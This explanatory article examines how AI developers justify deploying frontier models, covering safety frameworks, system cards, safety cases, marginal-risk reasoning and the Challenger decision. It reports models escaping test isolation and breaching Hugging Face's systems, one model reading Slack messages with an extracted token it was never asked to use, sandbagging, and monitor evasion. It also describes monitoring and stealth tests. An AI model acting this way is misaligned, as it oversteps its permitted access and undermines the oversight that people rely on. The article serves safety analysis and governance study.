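# Justifying the deployment of AI systems: internal safety evidence and warnings

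## Deployment decisions and the documents behind them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose AI models and then deploy them, which means putting them to use. Deployment is internal when the developer's own staff or systems use the model, and external when customers or the public do. Before either kind of deployment, someone at the company has to judge that the model is safe enough. The case for deployment is the whole justification for that judgement, whatever form it takes. The possible harms from the most capable models, called frontier models, are severe. They include help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and damage that a model does on its own initiative while working on an ordinary task.

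### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published three notices about it in the four weeks before, so the decisions leading up to the release are fairly easy to date.

Some of these decisions came during training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often with the means to run code or reach a network, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. A model can therefore do damage before deployment, and other OpenAI models had just done so during testing. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing their hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced, when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models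 and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next. The pause covered some of Astra's training, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and one large run did not restart until 28 August.

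On 7 August, as Astra's own test results were coming in, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. OpenAI's rules require safeguards for such a model even during development, so the company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

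According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass tests of whether it behaves as intended, then go through a period of restricted use, before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent (a model that carries out many-step programming work by itself). The card also describes monitoring of every internal use in which Astra could operate tools, with people on call who could stop the work.

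Release to outsiders needed a further decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now rated Astra Critical and considered the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first and that paying ChatGPT customers would get it "in the coming days". Notebookcheck reported that the rollout reached Plus subscribers a day after the launch.

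OpenAI restricted access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities more tightly, giving it first to a small group of testers and then to vetted security teams, through a programme named Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI asked Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Whether Astra is safe to deploy therefore depends on who gets which configuration.

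*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Astra's history has more decision points, because someone had to decide to resume training, to let staff use the model, to let the first outside organisations in, and then to widen access. The decision to deploy also stays open after launch. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that because test conditions never perfectly match real use, a developer should start with limited, monitored deployment and keep the ability to pause a model or roll it back.

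### What the tests and the monitoring produce

In a capability evaluation, the developer gives the model a set of tasks and compares its score with a threshold fixed beforehand. One evaluation of Astra consisted of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly a strong human expert's score, and Astra scored 55.78%. The comparison often requires some judgement. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. Counting the refusals as correct raises the score to 90%, and OpenAI used that figure. OpenAI treats all such scores as lower bounds because better prompting or longer runs might raise them.

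A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested for this by telling Astra to do badly on a programming benchmark and avoid detection. The first layer of its monitoring system caught 2.1% of the cases. Because Astra was instructed to sandbag, these trials don't show whether it would do so unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably, so a low score is weaker evidence of limited capability than it would be if the model could be assumed to be trying.

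Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a dangerous ability hold, and they usually produce a rate. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate should be read alongside results for harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%, so the gain in safety came with a small loss of usefulness.

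In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and try to get past a system's defences. They report the attacks that worked, or that a given amount of effort found none. OpenAI's automated red-teaming, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how much time and access the firms had, and OpenAI had let them see which layer of the defences blocked each attempt.

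Monitoring checks what the model does in actual work and raises alerts. In OpenAI's system for monitoring its own research, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. The same kind of monitor can also help with forecasting. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, once with Astra and once with its predecessor, and the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for the older model. In one flagged case, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra, without asking, extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

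### Four documents

Four kinds of document carry this material to the people who decide and to outsiders. Their names are easy to mix up.

| Document | What it covers | Who writes it | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier models | The developer | Ahead of the models it will govern, with later revisions | Staff who apply it, governments, the public |
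| System card | One model or model family | The developer | At release, with later corrections | Customers, researchers, the public |
| Risk report | The overall risk from the developer's models | The developer | At intervals | The developer's leadership and outside readers |
| Safety case | One system in one stated setting | The developer | Before a major decision | A reviewer, then whoever decides |

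A safety framework is a published policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards before development or release can continue. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, dates the first ones to September 2023. It also records that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, that four more joined later, and that twelve had published them at the time of its count. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to explain how its practices line up with new law in California and the European Union.

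The system card comes out with the model and reports its tests, safeguards and known problems, but OpenAI's decision to release Astra did not rest on the card. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group works from two internal reports, one of them a Safeguards Report, and advises leadership on the remaining risk. The safeguards section of Astra's card is a public summary of that Safeguards Report, without details that might help attackers. OpenAI changed the card after release, on 9, 22 and 29 September. One change corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, and another added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

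A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the overall risk of its models and explains its decisions to continue with them. Because it is not tied to a launch, it can cover a model that the company uses internally but never sells, which may never get a system card.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, require a safety case to argue, step by step and with evidence for each claim, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument convincingly shows otherwise. Someone other than the writer reviews the case before it reaches the decision-maker, who may be a board of directors or a regulator. In Buhl and colleagues' account, a developer that shows a model stays below every threshold in its safety framework must also explain, as part of the safety case, why models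 below those thresholds are safe enough.

### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Elsewhere, in energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies traditionally assured safety by following set design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that many people lost confidence in that approach after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because a company could follow every rule without examining whether its system as a whole was safe. With a safety case, the company has to address that question directly. The practice has since spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise buildings and self-driving cars.

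Safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024, when research papers proposed using them. The British government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both brought them into their safety frameworks. Part of the appeal was their record in other industries. But Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and that critics blame them for a false sense of assurance.

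Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, doubt that AI safety cases have inherited much from the original engineering practice. In engineering, a safety case begins with the design and runs until the system goes out of service. The AI papers mostly describe an argument, assembled by the developer once the model exists, that tests found nothing too alarming. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions at every stage of development, and not merely because test flights succeeded. They argue that if AI developers borrow only the name, the history of safety cases in other industries gives no reason to trust the result. That seems right, but the objection is to how people have used safety cases for AI so far, and it leaves open whether a fuller version could work.

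Nobody can yet write a full safety case for a frontier AI system. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write on behalf of the AI Security Institute that the field does not know how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe. OpenAI also described real safety cases as an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers therefore always have some case for deployment, but at present it is rarely a safety case in the engineers' sense.

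### Four kinds of warning

A warning is any signal from inside the company that a system may be less safe than the case for deploying it assumes. Warnings come in four kinds:

- A test result: in August 2026 OpenAI's evaluations of Astra came out so strong that the company could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability.
- An incident: OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.
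- A monitoring alert: OpenAI's monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- A staff concern: an engineer, say, tells a manager that the launch tests left out a configuration that customers will use.

The first three usually leave a trace, such as a score, a damaged system or a log entry, whether or not anyone wants them to, but a concern leaves one only if the person who has it speaks up and somebody writes it down.

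### Who holds the evidence

OpenAI sells access to Astra, and delay is expensive. Its tighter security alone brought what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research." OpenAI also ran most of the tests, keeps the monitoring logs, wrote the internal reports and chose what went into the system card. Some of this is hard to avoid, because only OpenAI could have replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks, and a full public account of its safeguards would help people defeat them.

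Outside testers saw much less. Apollo Research, a safety lab that looks for deception in AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but Astra often remarked on being tested, and Apollo advised that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. The AI Security Institute also ran short of time and did not finish testing how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent.

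OpenAI published findings that count against the launch, including that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the company's own monitors when told to. Readers of the card can weigh these findings but cannot check whether the list is complete.

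## What a developer has to show, and to what standard

OpenAI released Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Each developer sets its own standard for such judgements in its safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. Two weeks later, it still applied the test from the 2025 version when it declared Astra fit for release.

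The standards differ in which harms they cover, what they compare a model's risk with, how confident the developer must be, and who has to convince whom. Changing any of these can reverse the verdict on a model even if the evidence stays the same.

### Which harms count

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It leaves lesser harms to its other safety rules. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and describe a plausible way the capability could lead to a severe harm. The harm must also be one that the tools of 2021 could not cause at that scale or cost, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently meet these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

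Because OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers it can measure, it puts those that are hard to measure, such as a model that undermines its own safeguards, in a second group that it studies without thresholds. The awkward result is that a danger can face a weaker standard because people understand it less.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and gives no death toll. Google distinguishes critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, from tracked levels, which are meant to catch significant but lesser risks earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments of both kinds. The three companies' lists only partly overlap:

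| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under study | Covered |
| Hacking | No threshold | Tracked | Covered |
| Large-scale manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Covered |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) | Threshold | Under study, with some safeguards already required | Covered, at the lower tracked level |

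Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for the hacking ability that delayed Astra at OpenAI. Anthropic can still discuss this ability in a risk report, because the threats listed in the policy are only a minimum, but the policy recommends no safeguards for it.

The frameworks also differ in when they require protections. Google requires protections against misuse only for external deployment, but for automated AI research it also requires protections for high-risk internal use. At its High level, which is below Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse only before deployment.

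### Compared with what

A claim that a model adds little risk needs a baseline. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares what a novice could do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year matters because small increases compound. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous model, no single release would look alarming, but the last would leave the novice about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start (1.1 to the tenth power).

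For automated research, Anthropic mainly looks at the trend in AI progress. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. In July 2026 Anthropic settled a disputed case, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but other factors keep the overall pace level. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because a level trend may well continue instead of accelerating.

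The comparison that most influences deployment decisions is with other developers. Absolute risk is the risk a system poses in itself, and marginal risk is what it adds to the risk already posed by other developers' systems. Anthropic's policy used to address only absolute risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

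Some developers also consider benefits. In each risk report, Anthropic has to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. Google wants safeguards in proportion to the expected risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation." OpenAI's list of considerations for its Safety Advisory Group includes the model's capability, the threat, the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models, but not benefits.

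Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable in principle, and doctors do it with every risky medicine. But the patient who takes the medicine is usually the person it may cure, whereas an engineered pandemic would reach people who had never used the model. Anthropic may also count benefits of its own position, such as its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. These benefits may be real, but Anthropic would be judging them while also profiting from them.

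### The marginal-risk argument

Spelled out, the argument for going ahead on marginal grounds has four premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers' systems.
2. Other developers have similarly dangerous systems, or soon will, and will go ahead whatever this developer does.
3. If this developer held back, the total would therefore fall only a little.
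4. Going ahead has benefits, which include safety research and a voice in policy that a developer would lose by falling behind.
5. So the developer may go ahead, even with a system whose absolute risk would be unacceptable if it were the only one.

Anthropic gives a version of this as its reason for the rewrite. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

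The third premise rests partly on arithmetic. If five developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9% (1 − 0.99^5). Each developer can truthfully say that it adds about one percentage point. If the 1% is a yearly figure and nothing changes, the combined chance reaches about 40% over ten years.

How much good one developer does by withdrawing depends on how the other four respond:

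| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All five at 1% | 4.9% |
| One withdraws, the others stay at 1% | 3.9% |
| One withdraws, its customers and staff move to the others, and each of them rises to 1.25% | 4.9% |
| One withdraws, the race slows, and each of the others falls to 0.75% | 3.0% |
| All five stay and hold themselves to 0.1% | 0.5% |

Withdrawal achieves nothing if the risk simply moves to competitors, but if the race slows, it achieves about twice as much as one would expect from the developer's own share. Anthropic's worry about weaker competitors setting the pace concerns the first outcome. Nobody can observe in advance how competitors would respond, and a developer has a commercial reason to expect them to carry on.

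Misuse risks often overlap because several models could help the same attacker. This makes it easier for each developer to argue that its own model adds little risk, even though the combined result is worse for everyone. Suppose an attacker needs help from one model, and five models would give it. If only one developer tightened its safeguards, the attacker would use another model, so the marginal risk of each model is zero. Yet the five developers could prevent the attack if they all tightened their safeguards. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued more generally in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

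Sabotage differs from misuse because, if a developer kept its own model switched off, a competitor's model would not sabotage the developer instead. Google seems to make a similar distinction. It lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among its considerations for misuse, but not among those for automated AI research.

Critics of marginal reasoning can accept the arithmetic and still object that this is a collective-action problem, because each developer follows an argument that looks sound from its own position, but together they produce a total risk that none of them would have chosen. On this view, a standard should be judged by what happens when every developer adopts it, and a standard of absolute risk does far better, as the last row of the table illustrates. In practice, someone has to enforce a common standard. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally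 judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and OpenAI has called for collective action among developers combined with government intervention.

The reply shows that developers need a common rule, but not that one of them would improve matters by stopping alone. The marginal argument is still weak for whichever developer is ahead, because the second premise is false until a competitor catches up. The argument is strongest for a model whose dangerous abilities are already widely available with few safeguards.

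Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their own use of the marginal risk argument. When Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and protections with competitors' in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe in the report the benefits of continuing and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution is small.

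Normally Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, approve a risk report and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The Trust is a body outside the company's management that chooses some of the directors. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The two executives then no longer make the final decision, but the officer's duties include judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer may well decide whether the role was major.

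OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If every developer followed this rule, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. But OpenAI also counts the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, without applying any of these conditions.

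### How much confidence

All three companies state their standards in words rather than as probabilities. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration advises designers of large aircraft to limit any failure that would be catastrophic to about one in a billion flight hours. Feakins and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe", so somebody still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

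Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument." For known chemical and biological weapons, for instance, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. This is a recommendation for the industry, so Anthropic's own plans are a better guide to what it will do. It expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons and for misaligned systems but does not guarantee it.

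Anthropic's commitment is weakest for novel weapons and automated research. It states no such expectation there, although these are the areas where it recommends the most. For both, it recommends security at roughly the level that the research organisation RAND calls SL4, which should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. For novel weapons, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, extensive logging of its internal work, and outside review.

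OpenAI's test is whether its Safety Advisory Group is "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the group is not confident, it can ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower deployment. Google asks whether the risk that remains after safeguards is at "an acceptable level", and it draws on a safety case to decide this for a model at a critical capability level. Google acknowledges that such assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

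There is a decent argument for loose wording. Anthropic's earlier policies listed the controls that each future level of capability would require, and the company found such lists too rigid for models that nobody had built yet, since a list can include the wrong controls. But an employee or an outsider can check whether a developer has done what is on a list, whereas a developer asked for a "strong argument" falls short only when someone with authority judges the argument weak. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

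The evidence has also become harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

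### Who has to convince whom

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. One company might launch a model only if it is at least 95% sure the model is safe, while another might hold a model back only if it is at least 95% sure the model is dangerous. If both look at the same tests and put the chance that a model is safe at 70%, the first will hold it back and the second will launch it.

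Before deployment, the developer officially has the burden of proof, as it does in Buhl and colleagues' definition of a safety case. In 2024 Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, instead of a fixed set of tests. OpenAI similarly tightened its controls on Astra before it had established that the model was Critical.

OpenAI's written procedure is more lenient. If a model's automated test scores stay below preset levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. The group can order deeper study but does not have to, so low scores can be enough, even though OpenAI treats them as lower bounds on the model's capability.

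The Hugging Face incident illustrates the danger of assuming that a model lacks a capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The model went unmonitored because nobody had shown that it needed monitoring.

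### The Challenger teleconference

A burden of proof can also reverse without any change in the rule. The best-known example is the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster motors, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch. They expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C). On the coldest earlier launch, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had got past one of them than on any other flight. Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings were at least that warm.

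The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, reconstructed what followed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it. The managers objected, with good reason, that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not obviously explain the damage. When they asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not, and could tell them only that a colder launch was "away from goodness" in the data they had.

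Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, and the engineers had no vote. Lund later told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He and his colleagues had tried to prove that the motor would fail, but could not.

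The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It described the reversed burden of proof most directly in the case of another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter and had worried about ice on the launch pad. The Commission found that NASA appeared to be requiring Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe.

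The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), explained how this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Marshall expected a contractor to defend its recommendation with hard data. Thiokol had always recommended flying, so it had always had to prove that the boosters were ready. This time it recommended against flying, so under the same rule it had to prove that they were not. After years of flights that returned with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers had also come to accept some damage as normal. Customer pressure helps explain why Thiokol's managers gave way, but Vaughan's account better explains why the demand for proof seemed ordinary at the time. Lund testified that he noticed the reversal only several days later.

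Better evidence was available in the full flight record. The Commission found O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was 35 in 10,626, or about one in 300. The Commission chose its dividing line in hindsight, so that figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, but the pattern is still clear. Thiokol's engineers had not included the undamaged flights in their comparison, and they had only an afternoon to prepare their charts. Whoever carries the burden of proof has to do the analysis, and someone who raises a concern the night before a launch has very little time to do it.

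### Rules that require proof of danger

Parts of the current AI frameworks shift the burden of proof in a similar way, and they do so in their written rules. Before release, OpenAI's advisory group has to be confident that the safeguards work. After release, OpenAI undertakes to review them if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. A doubt that would have delayed the launch may be too weak to reopen the decision a week later.

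Google similarly requires a fresh assessment of an updated model only if the model is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the difference could materially undermine the earlier justification. Companies need some rule like this because they couldn't rebuild the whole case for every small update. But errors in the original case then carry over to new versions until someone finds a reason to re-examine it.

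Anthropic's commitments about competitors have the same structure. If a model crosses its automated-research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay it until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases the promise does not apply, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

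Two of OpenAI's rules put the burden of proof on those who want to lower safeguards or continue work. Under its rule on marginal risk, the company must confirm a competitor's conduct before it may lower its own safeguards, and it must keep them in place if it is uncertain. Under its rule for top-priority monitoring alerts, staff do not need proof of harm before they pause the work.

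## How test results become an argument for safety

OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks. To argue from this result that Astra is safe to release, whoever carries the burden of proof has to explain why those jailbreaks resemble the ones attackers will use, why failing to refuse about one in twelve is tolerable, and what else would stop an attacker who got through. In a safety case, the developer writes these explanations down so that other people can check them.

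### Claims, arguments and evidence

The writer of a safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. At every step, the writer also gives an argument, which is the reason the narrower claims or the evidence are enough to establish the claim above. Engineers call this method claims, arguments and evidence.

*MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, gives an example in which the top claim is that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. This requires that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. Safe operation requires competent crews, and crews stay competent only if they fly often enough. The evidence that they do includes logbooks and the flying hours allocated to the fleet. If there are too few hours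 for every crew to stay in practice, the claim about competence fails, and the claims above it lose their support.

Writing the steps down can also expose a claim that is false or incomplete. The claim "All aircrew are qualified" is false for training units, which fly with unqualified people on board, so the manual replaces it with the claim that every crew member is either qualified or learning from a qualified instructor. The claim that flying orders deal with the hazards assumes that somebody has identified all the credible ones, so the writer has to justify that assumption elsewhere in the case.

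Suppose a developer claims that novices could not use its AI model to make a biological weapon, and offers the model's low score on virology questions as evidence. The score supports the claim only if the questions cover the difficult steps, the model did not deliberately underperform, and users could not get much more help from it with better prompts or tools. Feakins and colleagues found this kind of reasoning missing from a published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. At one point, the template attaches evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks without explaining why the evidence supports that claim.

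### Inability, safeguards and trust

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the arguments a developer can make by the reason they give for the harm not happening. Three of their categories cover nearly everything developers argue today:

| Type of argument | Why the harm would not happen | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
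|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do it | Capability evaluations | Better prompts or tools, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
| Safeguards | Something would stop the model or the person misusing it | Red-teaming and monitoring | An attack that nobody tried |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do it but would not | Behaviour in tests, and study of the model's training and internal activity | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |

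The simplest safety argument is that a model is unable to cause harm, but this argument stops working as models improve. Astra scored well above OpenAI's threshold on virology troubleshooting, so OpenAI could not use that test to argue that Astra was unable to help. Developers then have to rely on safeguards or on the model's trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is particularly hard to establish by testing, because a model that often remarks that it is being tested, as Astra does, may behave differently outside tests.

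### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit safety arguments any developer has made about a real model. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, sets out the argument and applies it to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

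Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reconstructed the argument and then tried to break it. DeepMind's top claim was that the model, in a particular deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned." The claim rested on two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is knowledge of what the model is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge.
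- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

The logic is valid. If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either of them cannot cause it.

DeepMind supported the first branch mostly with reasoning. It cited published work on deceptive models to show that situational awareness is necessary. For stealth, it compared models to employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

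The second branch rested on two sets of tests. In five stealth evaluations, DeepMind compared the model's performance with humans'. In one, the model had to remove traces of its actions, and in another it had to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Eleven other evaluations measured situational awareness, mostly by checking whether the model noticed and removed an obstacle in its own computing environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the humans on stealth and failed the situational awareness tests.

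Testing for both abilities strengthens the argument, but by how much depends on whether both sets of tests could go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of the first branch, 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the model lacks at least one ability is 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), and the reader can be about 86% confident in the whole argument (0.9 × 0.96). But if one flaw, such as deliberate underperformance, would spoil both sets of tests, the second set adds nothing and the figure falls to 72% (0.9 × 0.8). Even perfect tests could not raise it above 90%, because they provide no evidence for the first branch.

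### What the outside reviewers found

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly, releasing its evaluations, and listing many of the argument's weaknesses, but they also found serious gaps.

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm." Elsewhere it had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, but left the exact threshold to society. A reviewer cannot check a claim that severe harm will not happen without knowing what counts as severe, so Barrett and colleagues defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

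It was also unclear what system the claim covered. A deployed model works with other software that assembles its prompts, stores its memories, gives it tools and links its actions, while monitors and people oversee it. The reviewers counted eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model itself. This gap matters because the other components can supply what the model lacks. Stored memories and prompts can give the model information about its situation, and a series of individually harmless actions can get past monitors that check each action separately.

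DeepMind described the setting only as "internal deployment." That could mean DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes products used by billions of people, such as Android and Search. The consequences of a mistake would be very different in the two cases.

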